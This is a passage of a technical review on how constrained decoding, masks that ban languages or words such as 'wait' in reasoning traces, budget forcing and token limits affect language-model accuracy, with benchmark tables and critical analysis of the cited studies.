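| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points when answers in any format counted. Adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points, so Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mask.

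The stricter column, however, suggests that the mask hardly changed the number of answers that were both correct and valid, if the prompts in the two tests were comparable. Without the mask, the models often reached the right answer in a response that broke the requested format. The mask made them do the whole task in JSON.

Some of the loss may come from copying answers into JSON or grading the copies, rather than from worse reasoning. The 7B model scored 71.4% with an ordinary prompt but only 52.8% when it drafted freely and then converted the draft to JSON. If its drafts were about as accurate as its ordinary responses, copying or grading accounts for the 18.6-point drop. One possible cause is that mathematical notation often uses backslashes, which the model must double in JSON.

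### Ten models with matched prompts

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and expected format the same and switched only the mask on or off. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved the tasks, and the largest only extracted answers from other models' free text.

A format constraint enforces the JSON but allows any text as the answer, while a validity constraint also restricts the answer using knowledge about possible answers. The validity constraint required exactly four letters for Last Letter and a non-negative integer for GSM8K.

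The table shows accuracy on Last Letter for two response formats. In "JSON throughout", the model reasons inside the JSON object. In "free text, then JSON", the model reasons in free text and then writes a JSON object containing only the answer. This method comes from *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group. "Format" means a format constraint, and "both" adds the validity constraint.

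| Model | JSON throughout, no mask | JSON throughout, format | JSON throughout, both | Free text then JSON, no mask | Free text then JSON, format | Free text then JSON, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 8.4% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6% | 55.8% | 56.7% | 55.2% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
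| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 60.9% | 61.6% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 63.4% |

The format constraint never lowered a score. Its largest gains, such as the rise from 23.1% to 86.7% for Qwen3.5 9B, probably come largely from strict grading. The graders failed a response if the model put correct JSON inside a Markdown code block or wrote an explanation before it. On GSM8K, they could parse only 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's unmasked JSON responses. Many developers would strip the code block automatically and get much of the same benefit without a mask.

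Validity constraints helped more when models already followed the format. For free text followed by JSON, they added between 1.0 and 17.4 percentage points. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the constraint, which ruled out three-letter answers, it answered "oyaa". In another case, the constraint changed "H E N E" to "HENE". These gains come from setting the answer's length in the decoder, which developers can do only if they know the length in advance.

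A constraint that conflicts with the prompt can instead lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but allowed them to output only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, even though the alternatives could express the same judgement.

Models usually did worse when they wrote JSON throughout than when they wrote free text followed by JSON, even when both constraints applied in each case. On Last Letter, the difference was 69 points for Llama 3 8B but only 2.4 for Qwen3.5 27B, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better with JSON throughout. On GSM8K, eight of nine models did better with free text followed by JSON, by 0.5 to 12.4 points, and the ninth scored the same with both formats.

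### Can masking lower expected accuracy?

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a mask cannot lower expected accuracy. With plain sampling, expected accuracy is the probability that the model writes the correct answer after a given prompt and reasoning. Masking divides this probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step towards that answer. These totals are at most 1, so masking cannot make the correct answer less likely, and it makes the answer more likely if it removes any probability along the way.

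The proof assumes that the mask allows the correct answer, and that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask. It also assumes that an answer the parser cannot read counts as wrong, even if a person would accept it.

This result is compatible with the distortion that masking causes. If 001 is the correct answer in the three-digit example, masking raises its probability from 1/8 to 1/4, but conditioning on validity would raise it to 1/3. The theorem compares masking only with unconstrained decoding, so it does not show that masking is the best way to enforce a rule.

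The theorem also doesn't limit how much the probability of a wrong answer can rise. In the PyTorch example, masking made the correct function name slightly more likely, as the theorem predicts, but it also made a wrong name, matrix_power, the most likely choice.

In the comma example, whether masking raises or lowers accuracy depends on whether the grader accepts commas. Suppose that without a mask, the model writes "89,000" with probability 0.90, "890000" with probability 0.06 and "89000" with probability 0.04. The mask leaves only the last two, which raises the probability of "89000" to 0.40. If the grader rejects commas, masking raises accuracy from 4% to 40%. If the grader accepts them, masking lowers accuracy from 94% to 40%. Rejection sampling would also give 40%, so this loss comes from the rule against commas, not from enforcing it one token at a time.

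The result holds even when the reasoning is not fixed. It applies to any complete response that the mask allows, including the working, so the total probability of responses that are both correct and allowed cannot fall. This fits the MATH results, in which the mask greatly reduced accuracy when answers in any format counted but barely changed it when only valid JSON counted. It does not fit another result from Reddy and colleagues, in which the 14B model gave correct and valid answers to 91.1% of GSM8K problems with a JSON prompt but only 86.4% with a mask. Either the prompts differed or the mask rejected some responses that the grader accepted.

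A mask that constrains a model's reasoning can easily exclude correct responses. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step" on the 2026 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Three models improved by 1.1 to 2.4 points, but Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The proof does not rule out this kind of drop, because correct solutions can begin in other ways.

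The effect of masking also depends on the sampler. Under the same grading rule, masking does not harm greedy decoding, because if the unmasked response is already correct and allowed, the mask removes none of its tokens. With top-p sampling, masking can cause the correct token to be removed. Suppose top-p is 0.7, and a wrong token has a probability of 0.60, the correct token 0.25 and a forbidden token 0.15. Without a mask, top-p keeps the first two tokens, and the correct one has a probability of 0.29 after rescaling. If the mask comes before top-p, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.71, which exceeds the 0.7 threshold on its own, so top-p removes the correct token.

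### Prompt, format, field order and mask

The prompt can have a large effect on scores. On Last Letter, with the answer restricted to four letters and the reasoning inside the JSON, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% in tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 77% in Kurt's. Kurt's prompt included a complete worked example in the required format, while the prompt used by Nguyen and colleagues did not. Other details also differed, but enforcement cannot explain the gap because both tests used it. Worked examples don't always help, however. Adding three of them lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on Shuffled Objects with an enforced schema.

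Even with a clear prompt, writing the reasoning as JSON can reduce accuracy, especially for small models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that asking for structured output lowered reasoning and writing performance in every open-weight model tested, and that masking added little to the loss. Recent closed models were mostly unaffected. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) questions whether they are immune, because Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points on AIME problems. The control prompt contained the same information in prose, so the JSON prompt's length or detail should not explain the difference. If the set had 30 problems, though, 5.3 points would be fewer than two problems. The paper also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

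The loss caused by field order is the easiest to predict and prevent. If the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model can't use the reasoning to reach its answer, whether it chose that order or a schema imposed it.

The mask does harm when it excludes responses the user would have accepted, such as a number with a comma or a correct solution in free text. It can also make a wrong answer more likely than the correct one, as in the PyTorch example, but the matched tests showed no overall loss from this on simple JSON schemas. Developers can avoid most of the known problems by letting the model reason in free text and masking only the final answer. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, doing this in a single response added fewer than 15 tokens, while a separate formatting step nearly doubled the number of tokens.

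## Barring languages and words from a model's reasoning

A mask can also be applied to the reasoning trace, where it bans a language or a set of words instead of enforcing a format. Researchers have used such masks to test whether reasoning models benefit from switching language mid-trace or from interrupting the trace with words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Both behaviours often become more frequent during reinforcement learning, but their frequency is a poor guide to whether they help, because the same behaviour can improve results on one problem, have no effect on another and do harm on a third.

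### Why traces switch language

A model given a problem in Chinese may reason in Chinese, switch to English for the word "undefined", and then continue in Chinese. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted such switches in responses to Chinese and English versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages.

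| Model | Last main stage of training | Chinese prompts with a switch | English prompts with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human feedback | 8.8% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human feedback | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for correct answers | 27.1% | 0% |

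Some language switches save tokens or avoid ambiguity. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and has a second meaning. Other switches bring in an English technical term or a stock phrase such as "Final Answer". QwQ-32B-Preview also sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

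Fine-tuning examples and human raters both discourage mixing languages, because the examples are mostly in one language and the raters prefer text they can read. A reward for correct answers does not depend on the language of the trace. Suppose four of eight rollouts mix languages and three of those are correct, while only one of the four single-language rollouts is correct. The group's average reward is 0.5, so the mixed rollouts have an average advantage of +0.25 and the others −0.25. The update therefore makes mixing more likely, whether or not it caused the correct answers.

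Li and colleagues examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model at successive points in its reinforcement learning. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% within 1,800 steps. At the start, mixed responses scored 0.438 on average and single-language ones 0.281. By step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, at 0.611 compared with 0.555, yet mixing kept rising. The sample may have been very small, since all the reported shares are multiples of 1/64. Li and colleagues call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because the released models they compared also differ in other stages of training.

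### Forcing a model to reason in Chinese

Li and colleagues then masked English tokens outside formulas in QwQ-32B-Preview, using greedy decoding. Without the mask, the model solved 90.6% of the Chinese-language MATH500 problems. Forcing it to reason only in Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems (p = 0.0017). The mask changed only responses that would otherwise have contained English, so the loss fell on roughly the 387 responses that had switched languages and amounted to about 7% of them.

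Using the mask to keep the model in Chinese hurt its accuracy on MATH500 but improved it on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. The model was already more accurate on these questions in Chinese (87.7%) than in English (84.3%), probably because its training data contained them mostly in Chinese, but without the mask it still drifted into English.

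The 5.6 points may overstate the value of mixing. A model that was about to write "undefined" has to use the highest-ranked Chinese token instead, which may leave it with an awkward prefix to continue from, as when the TypeScript checker turned "isPalindrome" into "isNaN". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint itself may reduce performance. The experiment measures the ban's effect on this model, and a model that had always reasoned in Chinese might not have been affected.

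### Choosing when to switch

If some switches help and others hurt, a program could try to allow only the helpful ones. To collect examples, Li and colleagues generated complete responses with and without a switch at a given position. They called a switch beneficial if only the response with it was correct, harmful if only the response without it was correct, and neutral otherwise. They included switches the model made by itself and switches they forced where both languages were probable.

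Of the 2,670 labelled switches on the Gaokao questions, 76% were neutral (they made no difference to the answer), 14% were beneficial and 10% were harmful.

They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activations, the direction of the switch and a few other features. During generation, the program blocks a switch if the probe predicts harm and forces one if it predicts a benefit. This raised accuracy by 2.92 percentage points on the Gaokao questions and 1.62 points on MATH500, averaged over five random divisions of the data into training and test problems.

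These gains are weak evidence that the probe works. Each division left about 24 Gaokao questions for testing, so 2.92 points is less than one question. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions, adding a point for each helpful intervention and subtracting one for each harmful one. On the Gaokao test questions, the average score per decision was practically zero (0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 across divisions). A probe trained on Gaokao questions did add 3.00 points on MATH500, so it may have learned something general. But its gain of 3.33 points on the 2024 AIME contest was only one of the 30 problems.

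### Restricting the script

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, restricted the writing system rather than the language. Their mask allowed only tokens in chosen scripts during the reasoning trace and left the final answer unrestricted. They tested three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The models solved logic puzzles, written in six languages, about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

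For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts, forcing the trace into Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy substantially. With Hindi, Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Forcing the trace into the prompt's own script gave the lowest accuracy. The models' intermediate layers may explain why. For Hindi prompts, those layers in the 70B model favoured mostly Latin-script tokens, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the final layers.

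For English, French and Chinese prompts, keeping the prompt's own script gave about the same accuracy as no restriction, while forcing the other script lowered it. (A French prompt with a Latin-script mask can still lead to English reasoning, so this says little about French.)

The Chinese result and the loss on MATH500 seem to conflict, possibly because the two masks had different amounts of language switching to remove. Li and colleagues counted language switches on 21.2% of Chinese MATH500 prompts for the 32B model from this experiment and on 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview. Logic puzzles also need fewer technical terms than mathematics.

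Wang, Lange and colleagues found more language mixing on harder puzzles. Harder problems also lead to more wrong answers, which is another reason not to judge mixing by how often it accompanies wrong answers.

### Banning "wait" and "alternatively"

Reflection words raise the same problem of interpretation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes R1-Zero, a version trained with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Words such as "wait", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during its training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at around the same point, so the surge may partly reflect the longer limit.

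Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Its wrong responses contained twice as many reflection words as its correct ones. Inserting one "wait" into responses that had none made further "waits" about 100 times as probable over the next 20 positions, much as repeating a phrase makes further repetition more likely in GPT-2.

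They then penalised eight expressions heavily enough to prevent their use: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". Responses on six mathematics benchmarks became about a third shorter. Ding and colleagues report an average gain of 0.1 points, but the plain average of their six scores fell from 41.5 to 40.9. Accuracy rose on two benchmarks and fell slightly on four, including both years of AIME problems.

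The 8,192-token limit gave the ban an advantage. Unrestricted responses to AIME problems averaged more than 7,200 tokens, so many must have run out of space before reaching an answer. A shorter trace is more likely to reach an answer within the limit, even if its reasoning is no better.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, used larger models and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Their method, NoWait, masks tokens that contain any of 17 words, including common ones such as "but", "now" and "any". They excluded accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

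| Model | AIME 2024, no ban | AIME 2024, ban | AIME 2025, no ban | AIME 2025, ban | Change in length, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 68.0% | −16%, −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% | 69.3% | 59.3% | 62.7% | −26%, −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 64.4% | −16%, −14% |

The models kept checking their work even with the words banned. In one response, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and verified its solution in both original equations without using any banned word. When no words were banned, it derived essentially the same algebra five times for the same problem. Since the models can reflect without these words, masking the words can test whether they are necessary but not whether reflection is.

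*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a narrower ban that blocks "wait" only when its probability is low. Low-probability "waits" tended to introduce passages that merely confirmed what the model had already worked out. Blocking them shortened responses without lowering accuracy, and necessary checks could still begin with other words. But this ban would miss some of the worst repetition. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, "wait" had an average probability of 0.88 in the 100 responses that used it most.

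### A contrary result

Even in the original NoWait tests, the ban did more damage to some models. Three smaller Qwen3 models that had learned from a larger model's outputs lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that such models depend on the wording of the traces they learned from, while models trained with reinforcement learning do not need it. The ban also did more damage on image problems. On the EMMA-mini benchmark, it shortened Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's responses by 60% and lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%.

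Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, later tested NoWait on six models as a rival to their own method for shortening traces.

| Model | AIME 2024, no ban | AIME 2024, ban | AIME 2025, no ban | AIME 2025, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.1% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 56.7% |
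| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 49.5% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 26.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 67.5% | 63.3% | 63.7% | 53.3% |

Every score fell. Qwen3-32B, which was almost unaffected in the original tests, lost 9.1 and 11.6 points. It was the only Qwen3 model in the comparison trained with reinforcement learning, and it did no better than the others, so this result does not support the explanation based on training method.

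The scores with the ban are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests they come from single runs on 30 problems. If so, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so the size of any one drop is unreliable. But scores fell in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

The losses were mostly on hard mathematics. On MATH500, no model lost more than 2.6 points, and one gained 1.1. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, four of the six models scored higher with the ban. A developer who tested the ban only on easier problems could conclude that the banned words contributed nothing to the reasoning, and miss a large loss on the hardest problems.

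### A mask or a reward in training

Developers who want traces in one language can also train for it. DeepSeek gave R1 a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language, and added it to the other rewards. If a correct answer scores 1, a correct response scores 1.8 in total when 80% of the words in its trace are in the target language, and 2 when all of them are. A wrong answer with a trace entirely in the target language scores 1, so a correct response never scores lower than a wrong one.

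DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model's traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the traces stayed consistent, accuracy on mathematics was about the same, and accuracy on coding fell slightly. A small loss on coding in one model of this size is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning, though researchers often cite the experiment for that claim.

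The reward avoids the mismatch that a mask creates, because the model learns to reason in the target language and later generates text under the same conditions as in training. This may be why mathematics performance fell much less with the reward than the 5.6 points it fell with the mask, although the two experiments used different models. However, the reward does not guarantee that the model stays in one language. R1 still switched language on 27.1% of Chinese prompts, even though only 0.38% of its tokens were in another language. A trace with that proportion of foreign words would lose about 0.004 of the language reward, which is negligible compared with the reward for a correct answer.

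Ding and colleagues compared a mask with training on the same model. They sampled half of the rollouts with reflection words banned, gave extra weight to correct responses from that half, and penalised the words more heavily in wrong responses from the other half. The trained model, which needed no mask, scored 44.7 on average, compared with 40.9 for the masked model and 41.5 for the original, and its responses were 16% shorter than the original's. But ordinary reinforcement learning, which didn't treat reflection words differently, raised the score to 43.7, so most of the improvement came from the additional training.

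## Inserting text to stop, prolong or start a model's answer

A generation program can also write part of a response itself. This is easy with reasoning models because a special end-of-reasoning token separates the reasoning trace from the final answer. The program can end the trace early by inserting this token or prolong it by deleting the token. Either way, the model has to continue text that it did not choose.

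### Budget forcing

Budget forcing stops or prolongs a model's reasoning by inserting text into it. To stop the reasoning at a token limit, the program appends the end-of-reasoning marker, often followed by a phrase such as "Final Answer:". The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning. To prolong the reasoning, the program replaces the marker with "Wait" when the model writes it. The model then continues reasoning, and the program can make the same replacement the next time the marker appears.

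Both interventions can produce prefixes that the model would almost never write itself. If a model has finished a problem and assigns a probability of 0.99 to the marker and 0.001 to "Wait", inserting "Wait" makes it continue from a prefix that plain sampling would produce once in a thousand tries.

Budget forcing appeared in January 2025 with s1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. With budget forcing, s1-32B beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Its developers reported that it scored higher with "Wait" added than without intervention, and that it often corrected faulty steps when made to continue. The comparison with o1-preview reflects both the fine-tuning and the forcing, so it does not show how much "Wait" contributed.

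### Does "Wait" improve accuracy?

Later tests on other models were less favourable. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, prolonged the traces of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In one of their GSM8K tests, accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 reasoning tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. Adding "Wait" does not explain the whole rise, because the program had capped the shortest traces on their curves below their normal length, and part of the rise came from removing the harm done by that cap.

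Their explanation is that each "Wait" makes a model's answers more varied. In a simplified version, answers are points on a line, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is another bell curve with mean m and variance τ². Writing s for σ² + τ², the expected reward is

exp(−(μ − m)²/(2s)) / √(2πs)

The expected reward is highest when s equals (μ − m)². If the model's typical answer is off by 3 and τ² is 1, raising σ² from 1 to 8 raises the expected reward from 0.030 to 0.081, but at a σ² of 100 the expected reward falls to 0.038. A model that is usually wrong therefore gains from varying its answers more, up to a point. Ghosal and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's answers did become more varied as they added "Wait", and they call the early gains an illusion because randomness produces them. This calculation is a loose analogy, though, because answers close to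 the right one get no credit on a mathematics problem. And if the model answers correctly more often, that is a real gain for the user, whatever caused it.

The clearest negative result comes from Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*. They allowed up to 20 forced continuations within a 32,000-token limit and averaged accuracy over 128 responses per problem, which makes small differences meaningful. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without forcing, then with it.

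| Model trained on R1's outputs | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.3%, 24.6% | 23.6%, 19.9% | 33.9%, 33.4% | 19.2%, 17.7% |
| 7B | 54.4%, 50.1% | 40.5%, 35.1% | 50.7%, 47.8% | 37.9%, 36.6% |
| 14B | 68.9%, 70.2% | 52.8%, 52.6% | 55.6%, 56.8% | 51.5%, 51.9% |

The two smaller models lost accuracy on every test, while the largest model's accuracy stayed about the same. The 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily as more forcing lengthened its average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens.

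Forcing a model to take a second look at its answers raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Let p be the accuracy before forcing, a the share of wrong answers that forcing corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which exceeds p only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p). The 1.5B model started with p at 0.293, so it had more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Its accuracy still fell, so forcing must have spoiled right answers at more than 2.4 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones.

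One of its traces shows how this happens. The problem asks for a length in a triangle as m/n, and then for m + n. The model found 100/13 and correctly answered 113 after 9,287 tokens. It reached 113 again after the first and second forced continuations. After the third, it tried a different method, ran into a contradiction with its earlier coordinates and settled on 15. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that a model which already checks its own work treats the extra prompt as a reason to doubt a settled result. Inserting "Wait" may also make the model more likely to report an error where there is none, because the word often introduces a correction in ordinary traces. They did not test this second explanation.

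The same self-checking could explain why forcing sometimes does nothing. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) blocked the end of Qwen3-8B's traces once or twice on IHEval, a test of conflicting instructions. The traces became longer but performance did not improve significantly, and the model already wrote "wait" without help. Inserting a better word does not seem to help in such cases either. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes training a new token solely to prolong reasoning. The token beat "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit elsewhere.

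Ghosal and colleagues recommend dividing the same number of tokens among several independent traces and taking the most common answer, which was up to 20% more accurate than prolonging one trace. Each trace stays close to what the model would normally write, so this method avoids the unusual prefixes.

### The cost of cutting a trace short

Many services put one token limit on the whole response, so a long trace can use up the tokens that the answer needs. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with Qwen models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Generation stopped at the limit, without an inserted marker.

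| Test and model | Token limit | With a trace | Without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B | 512 | 18.4% | 95.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B | 4,096 | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 54.8% | 68.4% |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 71.0% | 68.6% |

The effect was worse for the larger model because it wrote longer traces. Only 0.7% of its traces ended within 512 tokens, compared with 37.4% for the 8B model.

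For the 8B model at that limit, responses that ended naturally were correct 99.0% of the time and truncated ones 31.8%. The 67-point gap partly reflects differences between the problems in the two groups. A model tends to write longer traces for problems it finds hard, and it would get more of those wrong even with unlimited space.

Other figures from the same tests allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from cutting off traces. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the 8B model's accuracy was about 93% both with and without a trace. If the 37.4% of problems with short traces still had an accuracy of 99.0%, the remaining problems must have reached about 89%. On this estimate, difficulty explains about 10 points of the gap and cutting about 57. GSM8K is easy for this model, so difficulty should explain more of the gap on a harder test.

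The 31.8% also depends on how a program extracts an answer from unfinished text. When Nie and colleagues found no marked answer, they took the last number in the output, which is sometimes right by luck or because the model had nearly finished. They report that overall accuracy at 512 tokens would drop below 6% without this fallback, and take this as a sign that truncated traces rarely contain an answer. But the responses that finished naturally should alone bring overall accuracy to 37%, so the program must have used the last number for most of these responses too.

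A comparison on the same problems gives firmer evidence that truncating traces lowers accuracy. Nie and colleagues took 106 MATH500 problems on which every trace ran past 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 10.4% when they read answers directly from the truncated traces, and 35.8% when they gave the same traces back to the model with reasoning switched off and up to 256 extra tokens for an answer. Difficulty cannot explain this difference, and much of the loss evidently came from leaving no room for the answer. The model may have worked out some answers in the extra tokens, so the 35.8% does not measure only what the traces contained.

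Researchers can also measure the effect of a token limit by testing different limits on the same problems. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the program pauses each unfinished run every 8,192 tokens, copies the text so far and forces an answer from the copy, while the original run continues. A single pass over the problems therefore gives the accuracy for limits from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

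### Skipping the trace

If an unfinished trace can be worse than none, a program might skip the trace entirely. Qwen's models have a built-in mode for this. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did the same with a model that has no such mode, the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Their program began each response with a completed trace containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then wrote its solution.

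With no token limit, skipping the trace made no difference to accuracy on two tests of formal theorem proving, although the responses were 3.3 to 3.7 times shorter. On the other tests, responses without a trace were less accurate when the model had one attempt. Ma and colleagues also allowed several attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them succeeded. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, and it disappeared at the largest numbers they tried.

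Skipping the trace worked better under a tight token limit. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the model scored 51.3% without a trace and 28.9% with one when both used about 700 tokens. The endings were forced by inserting the marker and an answer prompt at the limit, so this does not fully make up for an unfinished trace. At around 3,500 tokens, single attempts scored higher with a trace. Nie and colleagues found a similar crossover on MATH500 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

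Skipping the trace removes the searching and backtracking that normally come before the solution. The solution still sets out steps, so these results do not show that step-by-step work is unnecessary. The model's training also still helps when the trace is skipped. On the AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench, the model without its trace did much better than Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no special training in reasoning.

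### Training a model to stop

Developers can remove the mismatch by training the model on forced endings. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model from Nous Research that reached its limit of 40,960 tokens on 60% of LiveCodeBench problems without finishing its reasoning trace. The researchers had the model generate long traces, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker at 30,000 tokens and fine-tuned the model a second time on the results.

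In the overlong examples, only the marker and the end-of-text token counted towards the loss, though the other tokens stayed in the prefix. This lets a model learn when to stop without learning to write traces that fail to stop.

| Test | Score before | Score after | Unfinished traces before | Unfinished traces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 55.4% | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7% | 46.8% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
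| GPQA-Diamond | 57.4% | 60.2% | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6% | 42.5% | 60.0% | 0.1% |

Before the training, more than a quarter of responses gave no answer. The training almost eliminated unfinished traces, but AIME scores hardly changed. Most of the newly finished responses were probably wrong, or their gains offset losses elsewhere. Problems that take a model more than 30,000 tokens may be too hard for it, unlike the GSM8K problems that took more than 512.

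The large gain on LiveCodeBench probably has another cause. In an earlier experiment, Teknium and colleagues trained a control model on ordinary examples instead of the forced endings, and it scored 46.0%. They suspect that the second round of training corrected a fault in the first.

That experiment also showed why it matters which tokens count towards the loss. It used 10,709 traces truncated at a limit of 20,000 tokens. When every token the model had written counted, unfinished traces became more common on three of the four tests, rising from 18.2% to 49.6% on GPQA-Diamond. Teknium and colleagues think the model had learned habits that prolong reasoning, such as starting paragraph after paragraph with "Alternatively". When only the two special tokens counted, unfinished traces fell to 0.6% or less, but the score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.0% to 35.4%. They raised the limit to 30,000 tokens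 to avoid that drop in score.

### Reinforcement learning with a limit

In reinforcement learning, a limit on rollout length affects a model's behaviour even without an inserted marker. Aghajohari and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 for anything else, so tokens beyond the limit never helped earn a reward. They trained a 1.5B model once with a limit of 8,000 tokens and once with 24,000. Each version's accuracy rose as its token allowance grew towards its training limit, then levelled off.

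Training for one limit can therefore create a mismatch at another. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a fixed limit improves accuracy within that limit but reduces the benefit of longer reasoning. To try to recover that benefit, the researchers took a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, removed the marker from its finished traces and used "Wait" to make it continue. The model used more tokens, but its accuracy did not start rising again.

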